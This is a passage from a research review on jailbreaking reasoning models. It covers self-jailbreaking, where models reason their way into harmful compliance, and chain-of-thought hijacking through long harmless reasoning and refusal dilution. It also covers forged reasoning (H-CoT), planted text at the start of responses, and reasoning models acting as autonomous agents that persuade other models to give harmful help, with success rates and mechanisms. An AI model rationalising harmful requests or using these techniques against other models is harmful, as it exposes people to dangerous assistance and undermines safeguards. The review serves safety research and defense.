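Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In more than 85% of these cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether each request was safe, three of the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because every request was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

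Nobody had taught the models to make these excuses. The open training data for s1.1, a set of 1,000 worked problems, contained none of the typical phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical." In *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, the security writer Schneier (2026) suggested that the models learn from human writing and "we are a pretty duplicitous species." That may explain where the excuses come from, but not why the models changed, since the original models had learned from the same human writing and refused almost everything.

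In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently found the same failure, testing the full-size R1 as well as smaller models on 2,000 prompts from a public jailbreak collection. In 93.7% of R1's unsafe answers, the model had first recognized the risk. This is much higher than Yong and Bach's 20% to 60%, mainly because Mao and colleagues defined self-jailbreaking more broadly. They included cases where the model decides it can answer if it adds a warning, which made up 57% of R1's self-jailbreaks. In another 41%, the model reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent.

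### Measuring harm and compliance inside the model

To find out what an excuse does to a model, Yong and Bach looked at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They worked mostly with s1.1-7B. To measure compliance, they gave a set of borderline questions to the chat model that s1.1 was trained from, once with instructions to help with everything and once with instructions to refuse everything. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a direction, *v*, that corresponds to compliance. They found a direction for perceived harm in the same way, using instructions to classify everything as harmful or as safe.

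They could then score any sentence in a chain of thought by how far the activations at its end, *h*, point along a direction:

score = (*h* · *v*) ÷ ‖*V*‖

Here *V* joins the directions from all the model's layers, so dividing by its length makes the layers comparable.

Before any reasoning had begun, at the end of the user's request, s1.1 already had a much higher compliance score than the original chat model, so training on mathematics had made it more inclined to help. The excuses in its reasoning then raised compliance further. Across 102 hand-labeled examples, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised compliance by 3.1 points on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9.

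A sentence and a score can change together without one causing the other, so Yong and Bach ran a test. Whenever the model wrote an excuse, they went back and had it rewrite that sentence until it was no longer an excuse, keeping everything before it the same. The replacement sentences barely changed either score (−0.2 for compliance and +0.1 for perceived harm). They also tried adding some of the perceived-harm direction back into the activations just after an excuse:

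*h* → *h* + α*v*

As they increased α, the model refused more often, even though the excuse was still there in its reasoning.

These scores are better for measuring changes in perceived harm than for determining whether a model considers a request harmful. Whether s1.1 seemed to treat the requests as safe or unsafe before it started reasoning depended on which text the researchers used to compute the harm direction. In the example they checked, perceived harm dropped at the excuses with either choice of text.

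The excuses models make in their reasoning are only part of the problem. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that making image-reading models skip the reasoning lowered the average attack success rate only from 44% to 31%. It also reduced accuracy on mathematics by about 9 points. The limited improvement in safety fits the finding that s1.1 was more compliant before it had written anything.

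### Fifty safety examples

Surprisingly little safety data was enough to restore most refusals. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its original chat model, adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the 1,000 worked problems. Each example, taken from STAR-1, showed a model recalling a policy and applying it to a request. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and the model did as well as before on mathematics and science. A Llama model's rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%.

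The retrained model still made excuses in about 37% of the chains of thought that ended in a safe answer, but it refused anyway. Its compliance score had also fallen. So the training seems to have worked mainly by making the model less eager to help with harmful requests, rather than by stopping the excuses.

The repaired s1.1 was still vulnerable to jailbreaks. Three common attacks succeeded between 14% and 17% of the time, and prompts from a large jailbreak collection succeeded 19.7% of the time. A developer who tested only plain requests would have thought the model was almost completely fixed. Adding more of the same training examples would probably not help much, since prompts from the same collection succeeded 24.6% of the time against the Llama model trained on 50 examples and 21.4% of the time against one trained on the full set of 1,000. Yong and Bach conclude that safety training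 needs to include disguised requests as well as plain ones.

Researchers disagree about how much this kind of repair weakens reasoning. When Mao and colleagues applied STAR-1 to Qwen3-32B, a model that could already reason, its score on a difficult science test fell from 65.7% to 54.6%, a kind of loss known as the "safety tax." Yong and Bach may have avoided it because they taught safety and reasoning together, but they also used far fewer examples and a smaller model. Mao and colleagues avoided most of it by rewriting only the part of the chain of thought where the model overrules its own judgment. Their training cut Qwen3-32B's average failure rate on five safety tests from 39.8% to 6.1%, while its average reasoning score fell by less than a point. The problem remains open, and *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) proposes another method for removing the tax.

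Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning training has to weaken safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can improve reasoning without making a model less safe, and gives a theoretical argument that this holds under plausible assumptions. Yet two of the models in which Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, though one started from a distilled version of R1. The training method alone probably does not determine whether a model stays safe, so a developer would have to test the finished model.

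### Steering the first few steps

Ghosal and colleagues studied six small open-weight models that can read images. One of them, R1-Onevision, had an attack success rate of 69% on a set of image jailbreaks, compared with 19% for the model it was built from. They protected models without retraining them by intervening while the models were still reasoning.

In their method, SafeThink, a separate safety model scores each step of the chain of thought. If a step scores below a threshold, the program discards it, inserts a few words telling the model to think safely, and lets it continue. The researchers usually had to do this only within the first one to three steps. After that, the reasoning tended to stay safe, perhaps because a model settles on its plan early.

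Across five of the models, the average attack success rate fell from 44% to 5%. Accuracy on mathematics problems with images stayed at about 63.5%, and responses took roughly 0.3 seconds longer.

The reminder had to mention safety, since simply telling the model to think again did not work. Generating 20 versions of the next step without a reminder and picking the safest also failed, because almost none of them were safe. By contrast, the models that Pathmanathan and Huang studied after deliberative alignment often gave several safe answers out of eight. Safety training apparently leaves a model with safe answers to choose from, which these models rarely produced without a reminder.

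SafeThink has only been shown to work in fairly easy conditions. The researchers chose the reminder using 500 examples from the same four jailbreak collections they used to test it, so it may do less well against new attacks. An attacker could also try to fool the safety model. The mathematics problems show that the method preserves reasoning, but they look nothing like harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal. Like DeepSeek's filter, SafeThink protects a model only when the person running the model wants the protection.

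### How far the findings reach

Yong and Bach took most of their internal measurements from one model with 7 billion parameters and tested their 50-example repair on two small models. SafeThink's results also come from small models, so none of these figures should be applied to the leading closed models. Those models get a lot of safety training, and if 50 examples can remove most of the failures on plain requests, a company that uses many more has probably removed them already. The evidence on o1 and o3-mini supports this.

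Mao and colleagues found the wider pattern in the full-size R1 too, so it is not limited to small models. Jailbreaks often worked even on the repaired models, so the pattern could also persist in closed models when they are jailbroken. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies such as OpenAI hide the raw chain of thought.

### Fewer harmful answers, but more detailed ones

Reasoning can also change how much harm an answer does once a jailbreak has worked. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, treat the harm in a text as a sum over its topics, where each topic's danger *f* is multiplied by the level of detail *d*:

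harm = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₖ*d*ₖ

Thinking for longer gives a model more chances to notice that a topic is dangerous and drop it, which reduces harm, but it also lets the model work out more detail on the topics that remain, which increases harm. The researchers prove the first effect, but their proof assumes that reasoning removes dangerous content faster than safe content, which is nearly the conclusion. They don't prove the second effect. The mathematics is therefore best seen as a way to state the idea, and the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

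The first effect is clear in OpenAI's models. o1-preview answered fewer of 520 harmful requests than GPT-4o on each of three existing jailbreaks: 59.2% compared with 69.4%, 18.2% with 26.4%, and 5.7% with 12.2%. R1 also answered a little less often than V3 on every attack. But reasoning gave almost no protection against the strongest attack, which the researchers designed themselves. GPT-4o answered every request and o1-preview answered 99.4%.

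To measure the second effect, judges compared pairs of answers and chose the more harmful and specific one. Human judges preferred o1-preview's answer to GPT-4o's about 63% of the time, counting a draw as half. Three language models used as judges also preferred o1-preview's answers, but by smaller margins. When R1 was compared with V3, one judge favored R1 about 63% of the time, but another found practically no difference. Lu and colleagues also compared ordinary models with and without an instruction to reason step by step, which should better isolate the effect of reasoning. According to the paper's text, reasoning made the answers more harmful, but the figure's caption implies the opposite.

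Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence on R1. They compared models in pairs, using only requests that both models had answered unsafely, and had two scoring models rate how helpful each answer was. R1 scored higher than V3, and R1-70B higher than Llama 3.3. The scores may partly reflect length and neat structure. But R1 was also more persuasive in the phishing test, where a judge rated its persuasiveness 3.78 out of 5, against 2.58 for V3.

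If an attack succeeds at rate *p* without reasoning and *q* with it, reasoning raises the expected harm per attempt when it makes the average successful answer more than *p* ÷ *q* times as harmful. On the attack that worked least often against OpenAI's models, that ratio is 12.2 ÷ 5.7, so o1-preview's answers would have to be more than twice as harmful as GPT-4o's to cancel the benefit of its lower success rate. On the strongest attack, they would have to be only 0.6% more harmful. Across all four attacks, R1's answers would have to be only about 1.5% to 9% more harmful than V3's. Nobody has measured harm precisely enough to say whether they are.

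## Chain-of-thought hijacking: refusals weakened by long reasoning

Self-jailbreaking happens without an attacker, but attackers can also exploit a model's reasoning. Reasoning models refuse a harmful request less often when a lot of harmless reasoning surrounds it. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on leading commercial models, then examined the internals of an open-weight model to find out why. The results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that o1-preview got harder to attack when it thought for longer.

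### Success rates on commercial models

The researchers attacked four reasoning models from 2025, using the first 100 requests in HarmBench. For comparison, they ran three earlier attacks that other researchers had designed for reasoning models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the answers were harmful.

| Attack success rate | Best of three earlier attacks | Chain-of-thought hijacking |
|---|---|---|
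| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 99% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 65% | 94% |
| Grok 3 mini | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 94% |

A lenient judge could have inflated all of these rates, but would not easily explain the gap between the columns. The number of tries matters more, because a program wrote the prompts with the help of another language model and revised them using feedback from the target. The rates therefore measure how often the program ended up with a prompt that worked. The success rate per attempt, which the misuse formula uses, could be much lower.

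The rates also don't measure how useful the answers were. The paper's example, from GPT-5, is about stopping a child laborer from talking to the authorities. Most of the answer describes a supervisor sitting in on an inspector's interview, which a dishonest employer could think of without AI.

Zhao and colleagues had first tested whether the length of a model's reasoning by itself affects how often harmful requests succeed. They used s1-32B, a larger relative of the model in which Yong and Bach measured self-jailbreaking. Harmful requests succeeded 27% of the time when the researchers cut the reasoning down to a placeholder, 51% when the model reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt asked for long, careful reasoning. This result may not apply to models with better safety training, because a model that tends to justify harmful requests in its reasoning may do so more when it reasons for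 longer.

GPT-5-mini is a better test. Hijacking succeeded against it in 72% of attempts at the minimal reasoning setting, 76% at low and 68% at high. The test used only 50 requests, so the gap between 76% and 68% is four requests and could easily be chance. The results show no sign that more reasoning made GPT-5-mini easier to attack.

The conflict with OpenAI's results is therefore smaller than it looks. Extra thinking about a request can help a model recognize the harm, but hijacking fills the reasoning with material unrelated to the request, so the extra length doesn't help the model apply its rules.

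### Layers, attention heads and the refusal signal

Outsiders can't examine the internals of the four commercial models, so the researchers studied Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model.

A model's activations for each token pass through a stack of layers, 40 in Qwen3-14B, and each layer adjusts them. Roughly speaking, the early layers deal with simple features of the text, and the later ones with its meaning and what to write next.

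Each layer contains many attention heads, which move information between tokens. When the model processes a token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head then collects information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. A head that helps detect harmful requests has to put enough weight on the harmful words to pick up the information they carry.

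Zhao and colleagues found a refusal direction by comparing the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, much as Yong and Bach found their compliance direction. The strength of the refusal signal, *R*, is how far the last token's activations extend along that direction.

The researchers then changed the signal and found that it controls refusals in this model, rather than merely accompanying them. Removing the signal's direction from the activations raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding the direction while the model was reading harmless requests reduced the share the model answered from 94% to 1%.

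*R* also varies by layer. For a harmless request, it is positive in the middle layers and turns negative in the last ones. For a harmful request, it stays high in the later layers, and the gap between the two kinds of request is widest in layers 25 to 35. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the middle layers encode the strength of a safety check and the late layers its outcome. On this view, the model checks harmless requests too, and the late layers encode that they passed. The pattern is consistent with this, but the signal in the middle layers could also reflect something else that both kinds of request share.

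### How harmless reasoning dilutes the signal

The researchers next kept the request the same and varied the amount of harmless reasoning after it, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. *R* in the late layers fell as the reasoning got longer, both for plainly harmful requests and for requests disguised by a well-known older jailbreak. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, showed a weaker form of the same trend from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

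Zhao and colleagues call this refusal dilution and explain it by attention. Because a head's weights add up to 1, every new token competes with the harmful words. If a head spread its weight evenly, a request of 50 tokens would get 5% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.1% in a text of 50,000. Real heads don't spread their weight evenly and can pick out a few important words in a very long text, so the researchers had to measure what happens:

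attention ratio = attention to the harmful part of the prompt ÷ attention to the harmless part of the prompt

Neither part gets longer as the reasoning grows, so the ratio changes only if attention shifts between them. It fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, a drop of about a sixth. The researchers did not have enough computer memory to measure attention over longer reasoning, so they have no measurements for most of the range over which they saw *R* fall.

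The ratio also leaves out attention to the reasoning itself. The evidence on that comes from attention maps of ten examples, in which the model attended mostly to the harmless reasoning and little to the request when it began to write a harmful answer.

### What removing attention heads showed

The researchers checked how closely the attention ratio of each head in layers 15 to 35 followed the length of the reasoning, and picked the 60 heads whose ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning got longer. Disabling all 60 flattened *R* so much that harmful requests looked like harmless ones.

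Disabling that many heads might disrupt any model, so they also tested smaller groups and found that disabling six of the selected heads weakened the signal more than disabling six random ones. Among the selected heads, those in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than those in later layers, which suggests that the dilution begins well before the model reaches an outcome.

Some steps of the explanation now have experimental support, while the step that connects them rests on a correlation.

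| Step in the explanation | What the researchers did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker signal leads to more harmful answers | Removed the signal and counted harmful answers | Causal |
| Longer harmless reasoning weakens the signal | Varied the length and kept the request the same | Causal |
| Longer reasoning shifts attention away from the harmful words | Varied the length, up to 4,000 tokens | Causal, but the shift is small |
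| The selected heads support the signal | Disabled them and compared them with random heads | Causal |
| Lost attention in these heads is what weakens the signal during an attack | Selected heads whose attention ratio fell as the reasoning grew | Correlation |

Disabling a head is much more drastic than reducing its attention to the harmful words by a sixth, so the effect of disabling it is weak evidence of how much the smaller reduction matters. The head experiments also measured *R*, not whether the model refused. A more direct test would restore the heads' attention to the harmful words during an attack and check whether the model starts refusing again. Even then, the result would be about Qwen3-14B, and the commercial models might fail for other reasons.

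*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a sudden drop in the refusal signal of reasoning models and traces it to a small share of attention heads that suppress refusal. Zhao and colleagues instead found heads that support refusal and stop working well when the reasoning gets long. Both problems could exist in the same model, and a developer would want to repair them differently, by strengthening the supporting heads and weakening the suppressing ones.

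Zhao and colleagues suggest monitoring the refusal signal across layers and making models keep attending to the harmful part of a prompt, however long the reasoning gets. Nolan's Fortune article, *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (2025), reported that early tests of such a defense had restored safety without much loss of ability, but the paper by Zhao and colleagues presents these ideas only as suggestions.

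### Imitating a model's own reasoning

Eight months earlier, researchers at Duke University and the consulting firm Accenture had found another way to exploit a model's reasoning. For *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they wrote 50 requests on subjects such as terrorism and human trafficking and presented each as teaching material. In January 2025, o1 refused about 98% of them. When the researchers added text that resembled the model's own reasoning, the model started on the task without properly checking whether it should. Refusal rates fell below 2% in some settings.

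| Attack success rate | Requests alone | With H-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini (early test version) | 8.4% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100% |

Kuo and colleagues sent each request five or ten times and counted every attempt, so these are rates per attempt. However, they had prepared the added text for each request in advance, which an attacker would also have to do. R1 and Gemini refused so little without H-CoT that an attacker hardly needed it.

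The study also found that R1 often displayed a harmful answer before DeepSeek's filter withdrew it, so a user could copy the text first. The low rate of unsafe answers that DeepSeek measured with the filter on may therefore overstate how well the filter protects against misuse.

When the researchers tested o1 again in February, it had become less safe on several topics. They suspected that competition from R1 had led OpenAI to put less weight on safety, but they had no direct evidence. The change shows that a test of a hosted model can go out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

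A visible chain of thought gives attackers something to imitate, as in H-CoT, and can reveal which safety rule the model is applying. Kuo and colleagues therefore advise companies to hide any reasoning about safety. They note that OpenAI had already begun to do this on o3-mini's website, where "None" replaced the reasoning for certain dangerous requests.

Attackers don't need to see the target's own reasoning, though. The version of o3-mini in the study did not show its reasoning, yet text based on o1's reasoning worked against it 98% of the time. Attackers can keep doing this as long as some similar model shows its reasoning, as open-weight models always do. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for outside researchers to check for self-jailbreaking.

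Kuo and colleagues also suggest separating the request from any reasoning that comes with it, and letting the model see that reasoning only if the request is safe by itself. This wouldn't require hiding anything from honest users, but the system would need a reliable way to tell the request from the reasoning.

Newer models seem to resist H-CoT better. When Zhao and colleagues used it as a comparison attack, it succeeded 60% to 66% of the time against three of their four models and 11% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4. The improvement is uncertain because they used different requests from the attack's inventors and may not have run it as well. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that forged reasoning still succeeded more than 80% of the time against o4-mini and 17% to 52% of the time against models in the GPT-5 series.

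### Thirty-two open-weight models compared

These studies each covered only a few models. Li and colleagues compared 32 open-weight models, using about 22,000 harmful prompts, 56 jailbreak techniques and four chain-of-thought attacks. The four attacks used short text that imitated a model's reasoning and encouraged it to help. The researchers wrote a weaker and a stronger version, and placed each either in the user's message or at the start of the model's response.

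The position of the text mattered far more than its strength. The text raised the average attack success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points when it was in the user's message and by 35 to 41 points when it was at the start of the response. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful messages from users, but it rarely prepares them for harmful text in their own responses, so a model tends to continue such text as if the model had written it.

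OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was the safest of the 32 models, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The attacks still affected these three, though less than other models. On a large set of requests that included ordinary jailbreaks, the stronger text succeeded against Qwen3-Next 5.8% of the time when placed in the user's message and 10.5% when placed at the start of the response. For Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, one of the weakest models, the rates were 10.4% and 43.8%. On a similar set, attack success rates for both GPT-OSS models were about 21 percentage points higher when the text was at the start of the response.

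Reasoning protected models against these attacks. On one set of 520 plain requests, the strongest attack never succeeded when GPT-OSS-120B reasoned at length, but it succeeded 35.2% of the time when the model's reasoning was cut down. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B continued from the planted text by going through OpenAI's policy, and then refused.

This is the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found with s1-32B, and the type of text may explain why. Li and colleagues planted short text that openly pushed the model toward a harmful goal, so the model could reject it as it kept reasoning. Hijacking uses long reasoning that is harmless in itself, so the model has nothing to reject until it reaches the request.

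Without any chain-of-thought attack, four models that can reason briefly or at length had an average attack success rate of 9.3% with brief reasoning and 16.3% with long reasoning. But the 16.3% includes harmful text in the chain of thought, and the rate was 10.8% when the researchers counted only final answers. They also found that their judge sometimes flagged reasoning that discussed a harmful request before refusing it, so part of the difference between 16.3% and 10.8% may come from the judge.

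An average can also hide a serious weakness, because an attacker who can try 56 techniques needs only the most effective one. Gemma-3-27B was among the five safest models overall, but one role-play jailbreak worked on it every time.

The researchers also tried the stronger text on commercial models, mostly through the services' ordinary interfaces. On the same 520 requests, the success rate rose from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 1.7% to 59.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it stayed at 0.2% for GPT-5.2. Some services let customers write the beginning of a response, for example to fix its format, and Li and colleagues consider this feature a serious security risk. Companies can remove it, but good training may be enough against this particular attack, since Anthropic offered the feature for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the model still refused nearly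 everything.

### Why recovery on ordinary tasks may not help

Long or misleading text mostly doesn't damage a model's ordinary work, although one would expect it to if it could easily derail the model's reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, which tested nine open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They interrupted the models' reasoning at five different points and then let the models continue. They used seven kinds of interruption, including a wrong step, a false fact, random characters and the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

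The models usually recovered, reaching the correct answer in at least five of eight continuations on nearly all problems. Recovery was less common for the smallest model and after early interruptions. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps.

Doubt seems important for recovery. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check." The share jumped after most interruptions and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding the word "wait" after an interruption also helped many models recover, which is causal evidence that doubt can help. However, recovery could lengthen the reasoning. Inserting a paragraph of unrelated text more than tripled its average length.

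The exception was paraphrasing, in which another model rewrote the reasoning without changing its content. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. Confident, fluent reasoning apparently led the models to check their work less.

This may help explain why hijacking works on models that recover so well from mistakes. The harmless reasoning contains no mistakes to trigger doubt. Also, a model that loses track of a mathematics problem recovers by returning to the user's request, but in a jailbreak that request is the harmful part. This link is a hypothesis, because Von Recum and colleagues did not test harmful requests.

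### What developers have changed

Before publishing, Zhao and colleagues sent their prompts and results to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. All four acknowledged the report, and several were evaluating possible defenses. The paper describes no fixes, so the clearest documented change is still OpenAI's decision to hide some of o3-mini's reasoning.

Academic researchers have trained models to recover when their reasoning turns harmful. *AdvChain* (2025) reports that this training makes models more robust on 150 examples in which a safe chain of thought had been altered to lead toward compliance. *Self-ReSET* (2026) also trains models to recover, and uses H-CoT prompts to test two small models distilled from R1. Because these methods teach a model to notice that its reasoning has gone wrong, they should help most against text that pushes openly toward harm, and less against hijacking,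 where the reasoning looks fine.

Developers might also do better with shorter safety reasoning. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training on short safety reasoning worked about as well as training on long reasoning, and that training without any reasoning worked worse. If a brief check is enough, a model could make it before starting on anything else in the prompt. But a well-disguised request could still get past an early check, so the model would probably have to check again before it answers.

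The commercial models in the hijacking and H-CoT studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates should not be applied to the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may resist both attacks, just as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted the planted text. The newer models can also reason for much longer than those tested, and it is unclear whether the refusal signal keeps weakening at those lengths or newer safety training prevents this.

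## Reasoning models used to jailbreak other models

A language model helped write the hijacking prompts, but people designed the attack. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) automated more of the process. They instructed four reasoning models to persuade nine other models to give harmful help, and did not intervene once a conversation had started. If this works well, people with no jailbreaking skill can make many attempts. Misuse risk depends partly on the number of attempts, which a model's own refusals barely affect.

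### The experiment

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Each received a harmful goal, advice on holding a long conversation and handling refusals, and suggested ways to persuade the target. The targets had only a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. Every conversation opened with "Hi!" and ran for ten turns. The 70 goals covered violence, cybercrime, other crimes, drugs, self-harm, poison and weapons. Testing every goal with each of the four attackers against each of the nine targets produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies.

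Three language models scored each reply from 0 to 5 for harm. Only a 5, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success. This standard is much stricter than that of the self-jailbreaking study, which counted anything above the lowest grade as harmful. The researchers also scored 100 replies by hand, and their average scores closely matched the judges' (an intraclass correlation of 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, two of the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets of the attacks. The researchers could check the accuracy of only some answers, so a 5 means that the answer looked usable.

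As a control, the researchers put the 70 requests to the target models directly. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most answers with the top harm score, but only for about 4% of the requests, so the conversations made a large difference. They also changed how the models ranked. Claude Sonnet 4 had the third-highest average harm score on direct requests but was by far the hardest to jailbreak in conversation.

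### What the 97.14% counts

The abstract reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of the 36 attacker-target pairs produced a top-scoring reply in any of the ten turns. Each request therefore had 360 chances to succeed, so top scores on even 1% of replies could be enough for nearly all the requests to count as successes.

The actual share of top scores was higher than 1%, ranging from 2.31% of replies on drugs to 7.89% on cybercrime, including the replies to small talk early on. So 97.14% is a reasonable figure for someone who can use any of the attackers and doesn't care which target gives the answer. It is little help in estimating one attacker's chance against one target. A later update of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the figure as an "overall success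 rate" without explaining what it measures.

The figures for each attacker are also easy to misread, because they count every request on which the attacker got a top score from at least one of the nine targets.

| Attacker | Requests with a top score | Average harm score | Share of replies that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 1.85 | 19.6% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% | 2.19 | 16.1% |
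| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 1.70 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% | 0.55 | 31.8% |

Grok 3 Mini had a higher average than R1 because it kept prompting for more detail after a success. R1 and Gemini usually stopped at that point, and R1 sometimes refused to continue after identifying the jailbreak as successful. Qwen3 often revealed its plans to the target, or mixed up its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

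The targets differed even more. Here a request counts if any of the four attackers got a top score on it.

| Target | Requests with a top score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave a top-scoring answer to two of the 70 requests, and DeepSeek-V3 to 63. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample is small. In the 2025 preprint, Hagendorff and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for Claude at 0.8% to 9.8%, still far below the other targets' rates. But chain-of-thought hijacking jailbroke the same Claude model on 94% of requests, so its resistance to persuasion evidently did not extend to a different kind of attack.

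### Alignment regression

Hagendorff and colleagues call the wider problem "alignment regression." As models get better at reasoning and planning, they also get better at undermining the safeguards of other models, especially older and weaker ones, so a new generation could make them less safe. The researchers contrast this with the expectation that more capable models will be easier to align, which they attribute to OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment.

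A new model may refuse more harmful requests than its predecessor and also be better at jailbreaking other models. Older models are then exposed to stronger attacks, even though they have not changed.

The experiment is weak evidence for a trend across generations, because its four attackers all date from 2025 and the researchers did not compare them with earlier versions of the same models. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) provides better evidence. It tested four existing attack methods on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, and compared the results with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Stronger attackers succeeded more often, with a correlation above 0.84. Attacks on stronger targets usually succeeded less often, and the success rate dropped quickly once the target was more capable than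 the attacker.

The researchers describe this with a curve. They first convert each test score *p* to a scale without upper or lower limits:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. For the median target,

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The success rate is based on the best of the four methods, with up to 25 tries per request. For an attacker that scores 62% on the test, about as well as the strongest one in the study, the formula predicts success on 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one with the same score as the attacker, and 9% against one that scores 80%.

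Suppose the best attacker has the same logit as the target, and then someone releases an attacker whose logit is one point higher. The predicted success rate rises from 31% to 72% even though the target has not changed, which is an example of alignment regression. If the developer then replaces the target with a model that has improved by the same amount, the predicted rate returns to 31%. On this account, alignment regression affects models that stay in service while attackers improve, and developers can avoid it by replacing those models with ones that have improved as much as the attackers.

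The formula leaves out how hard a developer has worked on safety. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their test scores predicted, though the Llama 2 models among them were also known for refusing harmless requests. The Nature Communications results also suggest that safety work can help a model withstand a capable attacker. Llama 3.1 70B, an ordinary chat model from 2024, resisted jailbreaks about as well as the reasoning model o4-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

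### Reasoning, ability and willingness

It is less clear that reasoning makes a model a good attacker. To test this, Hagendorff and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it answers, the same instructions as the other attackers. When it attacked with ten of the requests, only four of the targets' 900 replies got a top score. They conclude that reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

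The gap between R1 and V3 isn't enough to show that reasoning makes a model better at jailbreaking. The two models share a base, which makes them a good comparison, but R1 is also better at many difficult tasks, so the gap could reflect general ability. The researchers had also refined the instructions through extensive testing for reasoning models, and different instructions might have suited V3 better. V3 also did better than Qwen3, a reasoning model, on the average harm score of their replies (0.885 versus 0.55), although V3 faced only a subset of the requests.

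The attackers that Panfilov and colleagues used were ordinary chat models, and the stronger ones did well. But they worked inside programs that gave them attack instructions, scored each reply and prompted them to try again. Reasoning may let a model do some of this planning and revising by itself, so that an attack needs less software.

*SIRAJ* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, though on a different task. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote attacks on AI agents with reasoning turned on and off, and it succeeded more often with reasoning on. This supports the view that reasoning itself makes models better at writing attacks, at least when the models are small.

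An attack can also fail because the attacking model refuses to take part. Panfilov and colleagues removed this factor by training their attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples until they stopped refusing. More capable attackers still succeeded more often, so their advantage does not come only from refusing less. In the Nature Communications study, by contrast, R1's withdrawals and Qwen3's confusion affected the results, and Qwen3 might have scored much higher without refusals.

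A company can train its models to refuse to jailbreak other models and watch for customers who try. Neither measure works on an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain it as Panfilov and colleagues did. They therefore advise companies to retest their existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

The ability to jailbreak other models may be more social than technical. Attacking models' success correlated most strongly with their scores on MMLU-Pro subjects such as psychology, and less with their scores in science and engineering. This evidence is weak because strong models do well on nearly every subject, so all the correlations were high. If social ability does matter more, tests for dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking will miss part of what makes a model useful to an attacker.

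### Persuasion as a source of cheap attempts

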